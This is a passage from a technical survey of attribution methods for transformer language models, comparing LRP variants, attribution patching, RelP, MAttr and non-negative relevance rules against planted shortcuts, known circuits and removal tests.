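| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

AttnLRP scored 8 to 19 percentage points higher than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama, but 3 to 4 points lower on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit was best. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. The gradient norm matched AttnLRP on the smaller BERT but was close to chance on Llama, so the advice from the planted shortcuts in BERT does not apply to newer models. The BERT results also differ from those of You and colleagues, who found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did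 on SST.

The ranking also depended on the choice of measure. One measure counted a token as correct if it was in the subject and had a positive score, or was outside the subject and had a score of zero or less. Gradient × input came first on this measure for every model, although its accuracy of 50% to 61% was at best slightly above chance. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure wrongly assumes words outside the subject cannot have positive scores. When they instead measured the share of all positive relevance that fell on the subject, CP-LRP narrowly overtook ALTI-Logit on GPT-2.

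Incorrect reference answers can affect scores even more. The earlier benchmark in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. That study reported a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the subject's rank) of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with the correct subjects. Numerical precision had almost no effect. Running AttnLRP as a modified gradient × input made it 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

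If the parser is right, we know for certain which word determines the correct verb form, but we are assuming that the model relied on that word. In "These keys to the cabinet", for example, "these" also shows that the subject is plural. BERT sees the whole sentence except the masked verb, so it can also use words after the verb.

Attractors should rule out a model that simply copies the number of the nearest noun. But in the five Llama examples the study shows, the subject comes directly before the verb, with no attractor between them. These sentences had the largest logit differences, so they may be unusually easy. Still, a rule that always picked the last word would have passed on all five, and the comparison's only baseline is random scores.

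### Prompts with one decisive example

Newer language models often learn a task from examples in the prompt. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which all but one of the examples fit two rules. For instance, changing "aa" to "aaaa" and "hh" to "hhhh" could mean either adding two letters or doubling the number, but changing "vvv" to "vvvvv" fits only the first rule. An attribution should give this decisive example the highest total score, or at least the second highest.

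We know that the other examples leave the rule open, but we are assuming that the model is also undecided without the decisive example. Ye and colleagues checked this by leaving that example out of prompts for Gemma-2-2B, and found that the model often favoured one rule anyway. The table shows how often the model was right without the decisive example when its favoured rule was the correct one. The last column shows how often erasing examples one at a time identified the decisive example as the most important.

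| Task: which of two rules applies? | Accuracy without the decisive example, favourite rule correct | Erasure ranks it first |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Type of verb, or type of object | 100.0% | 50.3% |
| Verb form, or first word | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective present, or title case | 68.5% | 51.1% |

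Each rule was correct in half of the prompts. When the rule the model preferred was correct, the model hardly needed the decisive example, so erasing it changed little, and the answer key was wrong about what the model relied on. This would explain why erasure found the decisive example only about half the time in three of the tasks. It doesn't explain the last task, where the preference was about as weak as in the adding task but erasure did far worse.

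Ye and colleagues tested six Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on each task. Erasure generally did best, which they expected because they had designed the tasks so that removing the decisive example should matter. Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients worst. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model to name the decisive example worked better on them. When the prompt contained more examples, gradient methods held up or improved on Gemma-2-2B, while the model's own answers got worse. The study did not include LRP.

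### Suppressor variables

These tests count a high score outside the answer key as a mistake. But an input that reveals nothing about the label by itself can still help a model predict it.

Suppose one scale shows the weight of some fruit in a bowl, and a second scale shows the weight of an identical empty bowl. If the fruit weighs s and the bowl weighs d, the readings are

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

A model can recover the fruit's weight s by computing x₁ − x₂. If the bowl's weight d is unrelated to s, the second reading alone gives no information about s. It helps only because subtracting it removes the bowl's weight from the first reading. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. With s = 3 and d = 2, the readings are 5 and 2, and gradient × input, LOO and LRP all give scores of +5 and −2.

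*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same formulas and counts the weight on x₂ as a false positive. The paper is aimed at scientific uses. A model might predict epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and use a sensor on an unaffected region to subtract noise. A doctor who saw both regions highlighted could wrongly conclude that both were involved in the disease.

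But the score of −2 correctly describes the model. If the second scale broke and showed zero, the estimate would rise from 3 to 5, and someone monitoring the model would want to know about this dependence. The "false positive" is therefore an error only if a reader takes the heat-map as a list of inputs related to the label.

### A method for removing suppressors

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which builds on an older method for linear models. It first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, for example with LIME. It then takes training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and scores each feature by how much it varies with the linear model's output ỹ:

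aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a constant that stabilizes the result. In the scale example, with λ = 0 and equal weight on all training examples, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0, because the bowl's weight does not vary with the output.

The local weighting can undo this correction. If s and d are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the scores become 0.67 and −0.33. The scores approach 0.5 and −0.5 as the Gaussian narrows, so the suppressor again counts as much as the signal. Gjølbye and colleagues derive a score of exactly zero for the suppressor in a nonlinear example, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which local weighting generally changes.

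PatternLocal can also give credit to inputs that the model ignores. Suppose a third scale shows s directly, but the model still computes x₁ − x₂. With equal weights on all examples, the third reading gets a score of 1 because it varies with the output, even though changing it would have no effect. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output in the formula, rather than the true label, so that the scores explain the model instead of the task, but this does not prevent the third reading from getting credit.

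PatternLocal was tested on artificial images in which the position or combination of simple shapes determined the label. It clearly beat the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, two edge detectors did as well or better. Edge detectors don't use the model, so a high score on this benchmark can't by itself show that an explanation is faithful. The networks tested were also not transformers. The method needs training examples whose features are aligned, as in standardized medical scans, and words in ordinary sentences rarely are.

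### Behaviour nobody planted

Tests with planted shortcuts are most informative about behaviour that resembles those shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Nobody had planted this shortcut, but it depends on a few words in a certain order, as do the two-token rules that Bastings and colleagues used. A model's reliance on how many words two sentences share is harder to detect, because no particular token is the shortcut.

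The user also has to recognize the shortcut in the heatmap. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the researchers knew what to look for, attributions could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur.

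Adebayo and colleagues compared heat-maps from models that had learned the shortcut and models that had not, using images without the shortcut to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. None of the methods could reliably distinguish the models. This is partly unavoidable, since even a perfectly faithful heat-map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. A monitor that ran on every input would eventually process an image containing the shortcut. But it could also raise false alarms, because attributions sometimes wrongly indicated that a model relied on the shortcut.

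In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people detect the shortcut unless the researchers had told them about possible signals. Even then, only a method that tests for concepts chosen by the user helped, and only when the signals were visible. Heat-maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not help. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

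If an attribution method fails to reveal a planted shortcut, an operator has good reason to reject it for that model. If it succeeds, the operator can reasonably use it to look for similar shortcuts in similar models, preferably after testing it on several versions of the shortcut. Success is only weak evidence that the method would reveal a dependence nobody had thought of.

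## Relevance of heads, neurons and features inside the model

Relevance passes through every component of the network on its way back to the tokens, so a researcher can also read scores for MLP neurons, whole blocks or attention heads (the attention operations that a layer runs in parallel). These scores should show which parts of the network produced a prediction. The researcher can test them by changing one internal value, without altering the prompt.

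### Three formulas for the same effect

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail, such as the order of two names. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt x, overwrites the value of component n with its value on the second prompt x′, and records the change in a metric L, usually a difference between two logits. This measures the effect directly but requires a separate forward pass for each component. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient. *RelP* introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ.

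| Method | Score of component n | Passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | L(x with n set to n(x′)) − L(x) | one forward pass per component, plus the two original runs |
| Attribution patching | (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n | two forward, one backward |
| RelP | (n(x′) − n(x)) · ρₙ | two forward, one backward |

All three scores are averages over many prompt pairs. The derivative and ρ come from the run on x. Here ρ is the modified gradient described earlier for LRP, so the relevance of n is its value times ρₙ. If n(x′) were zero, attribution patching would give gradient × input with the sign reversed.

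The earlier LayerNorm example shows when the LRP coefficient helps. For the vector (3, 1), the first normalized output is 1. If patching changes the 3 to 0, this output falls to −1, a change of −2. Attribution patching predicts no change, because all the derivatives are zero. RelP holds the denominator fixed, which gives a coefficient of ½ and a prediction of ½ · (0 − 3) = −1.5. But if patching changes the 3 only to 2, the output stays at 1, as attribution patching predicts, while RelP predicts a change of −0.5.

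### Agreement with activation patching

*RelP* compared attribution patching and its own method, RelP, with activation patching on indirect object identification, where the model completes sentences like "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to". The second prompt in each pair swaps the roles of the two names, and the metric is the difference between their logits. The table shows the Pearson correlation with activation patching over 100 prompt pairs, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

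| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
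| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |

RelP agreed better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. However, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the high values for small models may not carry over to larger ones.

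These experiments used LRP rules for normalization, activation functions and gates, but none for attention, so they can't show whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP handles attention better. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, since doubling every score would leave it unchanged. A few components with large effects can dominate it.

### Models with a known circuit

A circuit is the set of components that carries out a task. To check whether a method finds the right components, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) produces such models by compiling programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to parts of a transformer. Operations on single positions become MLPs, and operations that select and average positions become attention heads.

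One program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, the first MLP marks every "x" with a 1, and the second attention block averages the marks. The first attention block and the second MLP do nothing, so any method that assigns them relevance is wrong.

Compiled models differ from trained ones in ways that make them easier to explain. Tracr reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable, whereas trained networks often store several features in overlapping directions. Most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero. Tracr also leaves out LayerNorm, so its models can't be used to test LRP's normalization rule.

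Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream with gradient descent. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original model. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position. The program was then no longer an exact description of how the model worked. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

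Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained ordinary transformers to follow a chosen circuit instead. Their benchmark contains 86 small models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The training has three goals:

- The model must give the right output.
- Patching a component that belongs to the circuit must have the same effect as patching the matching variable in the program.
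- Patching any other component must leave the output unchanged.

Without the last goal, a network could implement the circuit correctly and still let other components affect the answer. The 16 models in the main evaluation met the two patching goals on all validation examples. Their weight distribution was also much closer to that of normally trained models.

Gupta and colleagues tested how well five methods recovered the connections in the circuit on these 16 models. ACDC, which patches connections and discards those with little effect, performed best. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while ordinary attribution patching did poorly. They did not test LRP.

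Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a worst-case test, reasoning that a method that fails on these simple models will not be faithful on large ones. This conclusion is too strong for gradient methods. The models had unusually small gradients, possibly because of their special training, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this as one reason attribution patching did poorly. A gradient method could fail for this reason and still do better on a normal model.

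Which components count as correct answers also depends on the intervention. When the researchers replaced components with their average values, only those in the circuit affected the output. When they used zeros instead, components outside the circuit also affected it.

### Learned rankings of components

Patching one component at a time does not show which components work together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *MATRYOSHKA ATTRIBUTION*, treat attribution as a search for groups. Their method, MAttr, learns a score sᵢ for each component. At each training step, it draws a random group size k and computes a soft mask:

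αᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ + cₖ))), with cₖ chosen so that Σᵢ αᵢ = k

Each component then outputs a mixture, αᵢ times its own value plus 1 − αᵢ times its value on the second prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the model's preference for the original answer. Because k keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for groups of every size.

The comparison used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of a task and a model, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its main measure, CPR, keeps the k highest-ranked components, patches all the others, and computes

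faithfulness(k) = (L(k) − L(0)) / (L(all) − L(0))

where L is the difference between the logits of the original and the alternative answer. CPR is the area under this curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

Arora and colleagues point out that the logit difference has no upper limit and that CPR gives most of its weight to large groups. They therefore added a second measure, compactness, which is based on how often the original answer still beats the alternative and gives small groups more weight. The table shows average validation results for attention heads and MLP blocks. DBM and Node Pruning are older methods that learn masks.

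| Method | CPR | Compactness | Backward passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAttr | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 |
| DBM | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
| Node Pruning | 1.35 | 0.36 | 3,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 |
| RelP, ordinary gradient through attention | 0.85 | 0.29 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 | 500–5,000 |
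| RelP, attention weights frozen | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100–1,000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 |

Here, gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two prompts, so it amounts to attribution patching. On the test set, MAttr beat AttnLRP on all 12 combinations, by 0.74 on average. Training MAttr for ten times as long raised its validation CPR to 2.30.

A ranking whose top components matched the full model at every group size would have a CPR of about 1. MAttr scores 2.06, which means that the kept components favour the original answer, on average, about twice as strongly as the full model does. A high CPR therefore does not mean that the components reproduce the model well. A ranking can achieve one by putting components that favour the other answer last. MAttr also trains on the logit difference that CPR measures. Its lead over integrated gradients shrinks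 to 0.01 on compactness, although MAttr needs fewer backward passes.

The results also suggest that freezing the attention weights can greatly lower RelP's score. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, RelP scored 0.25 with frozen weights, no better than chance, and 1.41 with ordinary gradients through attention. AttnLRP scored 1.40. This makes sense because the task requires the model to attend to the right name. But ordinary gradients were not enough on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where both versions of RelP scored 0.25 and AttnLRP scored 1.35.

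The Qwen result is surprising given RelP's high correlations on Qwen2-0.5B. The two studies used different model versions and components, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, a method may estimate the effects of single components well without choosing good groups of them.

MAttr's 500 backward passes need only modest compute and are run once, but they produce a single ranking for the whole task. MAttr also needs pairs of prompts with known answers. AttnLRP can score the components for each new input in one backward pass, which is closer to what monitoring requires. Arora and colleagues leave a version of MAttr with input-specific scores to future work.

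### LRP coefficients in the Jacobian lens

LRP coefficients can also help interpret an internal vector. The Jacobian lens estimates how a vector in the residual stream would affect the model's final layer, using derivatives averaged over many texts and positions. It then applies the unembedding matrix to get a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a good lens should show "Mars" at some layer, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

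The R-lens, a variant from August 2026, applies LRP rules in the backward pass that computes these derivatives. It freezes the normalization denominators and uses the identity and half rules for the MLPs, but leaves attention unchanged. In mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral, it also freezes the weights that route tokens to the sub-networks.

The R-lens's developers measured how often the expected concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The lens brought no gain on the smallest standard model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token.

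The developers also tested the lenses on 30 questions that require two steps of reasoning. They removed the direction that each lens assigned to the intermediate concept and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens direction, except on two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. The test is small, but it shows that the R-lens directions affect the model's answers as well as producing sensible-looking words.

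### Attribution graphs

Scores for separate components do not show how one component affects another. An attribution graph adds this information for a single input. Its nodes are the tokens, the internal features active on that input and the output logits. Each edge estimates how much one node contributed to another, for example by

edge(s → t) = aₛ · ∂zₜ/∂aₛ

where aₛ is the activation of feature s and zₜ is the input to feature t.

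The features often come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few feature directions dᵢ:

h = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + e

The remainder e is the reconstruction error. A graph can include e as a node so that the numbers still add up, but this node has no interpretation. *RelP* tested how much these errors matter for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted performance, while removing those from the attention and MLP blocks did less damage. The small graph of readable features therefore depended on information that the features didn't capture.

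Many graphs hold the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, which is another source of error. Such a graph can show that a head copied the name "Tom", but not why it attended to "Tom" instead of "Anna", and that choice is the main part of indirect object identification.

Some graphs describe a replacement model, in which other networks imitate the original MLPs. These networks can learn to produce the same output through different computations. Suppose the original model computes *a* from the input in one layer and then *b* from *a* in the next. A replacement that can skip layers might compute *b* directly from the input. Its output would be the same and its graph would have no reconstruction error, but *a* would be missing. Changing *a* in the original model would change *b*, contrary to the graph. Researchers can detect this discrepancy only by intervening on the original model.

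Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids the reconstruction error and the need for a replacement model. Arora and colleagues cite two of their earlier studies in which RelP found neurons with real effects on the output. But the graph may be much larger, judging by the Pythia results.

### Self-repair

All these checks assume that removing a component shows how much it contributed. Self-repair can break this assumption, because later layers may compensate for the missing component. Suppose head A adds 3 to a logit difference, and head B adds nothing when A is active but adds 2 when A is missing. Removing A then lowers the logit difference by only 1, while an attribution for the original run would give A a score of 3 and B a score of 0.

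Both numbers for A are correct. A supplied 3 units in the original run, but the model would have lost only 1 unit without it. An operator who wants to disable the behaviour also needs to know about B, but neither an attribution from the original run nor removing B alone would reveal its role.

Normalization can also compensate for a missing component, even without a backup head. In a model with RMSNorm, a residual stream of (4, 3) has a root mean square of 3.54, so the first output is 4/3.54 = 1.13. If a component that contributed (2, 0) is removed, the stream becomes (2, 3), the root mean square falls to 2.55, and the first output drops by 0.35 to 0.78. With the denominator frozen, LRP would give the component a score of 2/3.54 = 0.57.

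Activation patching is therefore an imperfect reference for LRP. A low correlation between the two may mean that LRP's estimate of a component's contribution is wrong, or that other components compensated when it was patched. Replacing an activation with one from a similar prompt, rather than with zero, keeps the model closer to normal operation but doesn't prevent this compensation.

The comparison by Arora and colleagues included a ranking based on patching each component separately. On the test set, this ranking's average CPR was 0.92 below MAttr's, while AttnLRP's was 0.74 below. AttnLRP therefore produced slightly better groups than patching did, and it needed at most 1,000 backward passes per task instead of 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes.

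Self-repair is one possible explanation, but the results don't establish it. On the validation data, AttnLRP's whole lead came from indirect object identification in Gemma and Llama. In GPT-2 small, which has known backup heads for this task, single-component patching did better than AttnLRP (1.55 against 1.40). Other interactions between components could also explain the difference. Researchers can test whether a suspected component has backups by removing it together with the likely backups and comparing the drop in output with the sum of the drops from removing each one separately.

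## What is lost when attributions may not be negative

Most of the relevance rules described so far can give a token, head or neuron a negative score when it lowers the output, but many attribution methods cannot. Non-negative scores are easier to read and numerically safer, but they leave out or disguise evidence against the output.

### Four ways to exclude negative scores

Researchers exclude negative scores in four ways:

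- Clamping computes signed scores and then sets the negative ones to zero.
- Taking absolute values keeps the size of each score but not its sign. The gradient norm is similar, since a length is never negative.
- Positive-only rules drop negative contributions at every layer of the backward pass.
- Non-negative mixing weights restrict the model instead of the explanation. The model can use more or less of a component but can never subtract it.

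The best-known positive-only rule is the z-plus rule, which the gamma rule approaches for positive outputs as γ grows. In the same notation, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, adapted the z-plus rule to transformers in 2021 and combined it with clamping. Their method computes the relevance R of every attention weight and multiplies it by the gradient ∇A of the chosen class's score. It then sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads h in a layer:

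Ā = I + meanₕ (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the identity matrix I stands for the residual connection. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the token scores. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) kept both the positive-only rule and the clamp, but passed relevance only through heads that track certain grammatical relations or fixed relative positions.

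Attention rollout replaces ∇A ⊙ R with the attention weights, so its matrices are I + meanₕ A. It most resembles a positive-only rule because it multiplies one non-negative matrix per layer, but it has no negative contributions to drop, since the softmax makes every attention weight positive. Rollout also does not use the value vectors, which help determine whether an attended token raises or lowers the output. It does not use the output either, so it gives the same map for every class.

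### The case for non-negative scores

People can read scores as shares if none is negative and they add up to one. A signed explanation may instead assign 300% of the output to one token and −200% to another. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that mixtures of tokens are easiest to interpret when the weights form a probability distribution, and difficult or even impossible to interpret when some are negative. This argument concerns the plausibility of explanations rather than their faithfulness.

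Naim and Asher proposed "efficient attention", which removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on a head's output and keeps the sum of the weights at one. An earlier method with the same aim could produce negative weights. Efficient attention can too, although Naim and Asher offer a proof that it cannot. For example, if three tokens have values −1, 0 and 1 and softmax weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the method's projection turns the weights into about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15, which give the same output of −0.97.

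The numerical argument is stronger. Signed scores can become very large when contributions nearly cancel, as the earlier epsilon-rule example showed. If contributions of 100 and −99.9 share a relevance of 1, a signed rule without ε gives them scores of 1,000 and −999, while the z-plus rule gives them 1 and 0. Chefer and colleagues point out that such near-cancellations arise at residual connections.

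Their remedy resembles DynamicLRP's rule for addition. It rescales the two branches in proportion to the absolute value of each branch's total relevance. In the example, each branch would receive about 0.5, even though the second lowered the sum by 99.9.

The large signed scores correctly show that the two contributions nearly cancel at this step. Removing either one would change the sum by about 100, which is 1,000 times its value. But the scores can outweigh everything else once later steps multiply them further.

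### What disappears from the explanation

Suppose three tokens contribute 6, 1 and −5 to a model's output on one input, for a total of 2, and 6, 1 and −8 on another, for a total of −1. If a positive output means "accept" and a negative one means "reject", the model accepts the first input and rejects the second.

| Explanation | Output 2 | Output −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | 6, 1, −5 | 6, 1, −8 |
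| Clamped scores | 6, 1, 0 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Absolute values | 6, 1, 5 | 6, 1, 8 |
| z-plus rule, starting from a relevance of 1 | 0.86, 0.14, 0 | 0.86, 0.14, 0 |

The clamped scores are identical, so no monitor that reads only these scores can distinguish the two cases. The same is true of the z-plus scores. A monitor that also reads the output can subtract the clamped total of 7 from it to recover the missing −5 or −8. But if there were several negative tokens, it could not recover each one's contribution.

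Absolute values distinguish these two inputs but not some others. Contributions of 6, 1 and 5 have the same absolute values as 6, 1 and −5, although the first set adds up to 12 and the second to 2.

Positive-only rules can also lose evidence *for* the output. Suppose a small network rates a film review containing the words "enjoyable", "bad" and "not", with inputs of 10, 5 and 2. A hidden neuron responds to "bad", but "not" weakens the response:

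h = ReLU(5 − 2) = 3

rating = 10 − 3h = 1

The word "not" raises the rating through two negative weights. Without it, h would be 5 and the rating would be −5. A signed rule gives the neuron a relevance of −9, then splits this into −15 for "bad" and +6 for "not". The +6 equals the amount the rating would fall if "not" were removed. Setting negative scores to zero at the end would keep this +6, but the z-plus rule discards the neuron's negative contribution before any relevance reaches "not", so all the relevance goes to "enjoyable".

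### Why explanations stop depending on the class

In a deep network, positive-only rules can make the explanations for different classes almost identical. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced this to the mathematics of non-negative matrices. At each layer, the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix of shares, none of which is negative. Over the whole network,

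R(input) = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ … Zₙ⁺ R(output)

The choice of class enters directly only through R(output), at the far right.

Each column of a non-negative matrix is an arrow that points into the same positive region. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces these arrows with positive mixtures of them, so the range of directions narrows with each layer. In the limit, the product has rank one, which means that it has the form cγᵀ for two vectors c and γ. For any starting vector v,

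cγᵀv = (γᵀv) · c

The result always lies along c. Changing the class can only rescale the map or flip its sign.

In this example, a layer sends 75% of each neuron's relevance to the matching input and 25% to the other. The table shows the relevance for two classes, which start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For comparison, it includes a signed layer with shares of 150% and −50%, which also conserves relevance.

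| Layers | Non-negative, class A | Non-negative, class B | Signed, class A | Signed, class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.516, 0.484 | 0.484, 0.516 | 16.5, −15.5 | −15.5, 16.5 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 | 512.5, −511.5 | −511.5, 512.5 |

The non-negative layer halves the difference between the classes each time it is applied, while the signed layer doubles it. Signed rules can therefore avoid the collapse, but they risk producing the very large scores that positive-only rules prevent.

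The theorem assumes an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no input in common. Columns for different image locations are orthogonal when a layer processes each location separately, and relevance then converges only within each location. Real networks have finitely many layers, so what matters in practice is how far relevance has converged when it reaches the input.

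Sixt and colleagues tested a small image classifier and two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 images each. For one image, positive-only LRP on VGG-16 produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". They also replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and found that among the modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT gave explanations that depended on the later layers.

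Adding a few negative contributions did not always prevent convergence. A version of LRP that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1 still converged. Much larger weights prevented convergence but made the maps noisy.

DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those on a reference input, avoids the problem because negative relevance can pass through a negative weight and become positive. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this by propagating positive and negative relevance separately, DeepLIFT converged too. So the paths through two negative weights, like the one for "not", keep its explanations dependent on the class. The plain epsilon rule and gradient × input also avoid the problem because both allow negative entries.

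### Replies and evidence from transformers

Defenders of modified backward rules have questioned the tests with random weights. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025), Binder and colleagues showed that randomizing the upper layers probably preserves the scale of the activations. Inputs with large activations would then still contribute a lot, so a similar map need not be a mistake. Binder and colleagues also found that these tests rank methods differently from tests that remove inputs. These findings weaken the randomization evidence, but they don't explain why one set of trained weights gives nearly the same map for a cat and a dog.

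Zheng and colleagues defend these maps differently, arguing that they show which input information the model used and are not meant to score each input's effect. For a random network with one large hidden layer, they prove that filtering out negative terms produces a map approximately proportional to the input itself. ReLU leaves active only the neurons whose weight vectors point to the same side as the input. If all these vectors are added with positive coefficients, their components perpendicular to the input cancel and the sum points along the input.

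This explains the clean outlines in positive-only maps, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the maps to monitor a model. If the map would resemble the input even with random weights, a sensible-looking map is weak evidence about what the model learned. The proof covers only one random layer, though, so trained networks may retain more information about the decision.

Sixt and colleagues did not test transformers, but Chefer and colleagues report a relevant comparison on ViT-base, an image transformer. They masked pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, once using explanations of the predicted class and once using those of the true class. A method whose explanations depend on the class should do better with the true class.

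| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better), predicted / true class | Least relevant first (higher is better), predicted / true class |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only LRP | 41.94 / 41.93 | 43.49 / 43.49 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.03 / 16.04 | 54.16 / 55.04 |

The two classes are the same whenever the model is right, which limits how much the results can change. Still, the newer method's results improved on both measures, while the LRP results barely changed. The newer method's final scores are also never negative, but they still depend on the class, probably because the method multiplies by a class-specific gradient in every layer. Information about the class therefore does not have to be preserved through a long chain of non-negative matrices.

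The comparison doesn't show that clamping improves explanations, because the full LRP baseline was also positive-only. Another way to make LRP class-specific is to subtract the maps of other classes, which reintroduces negative scores. Chefer and colleagues cite two methods that do this.

### Checking the sign by removal

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed a direct test of whether scores have the right sign. It takes the token with the largest absolute score and measures that token's leave-one-out (LOO) effect on the model's confidence in its prediction. The explanation fails if the score and the effect have opposite signs.

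The study covered nine explanation methods and eight model architectures, including older recurrent networks and two transformers that answer questions about images. Liu and colleagues combined attention weights with different parts of the gradient to separate the effects of sign and size. The table shows the share of explanations that failed on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG-News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

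| Score | Yelp | AG-News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention weight × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

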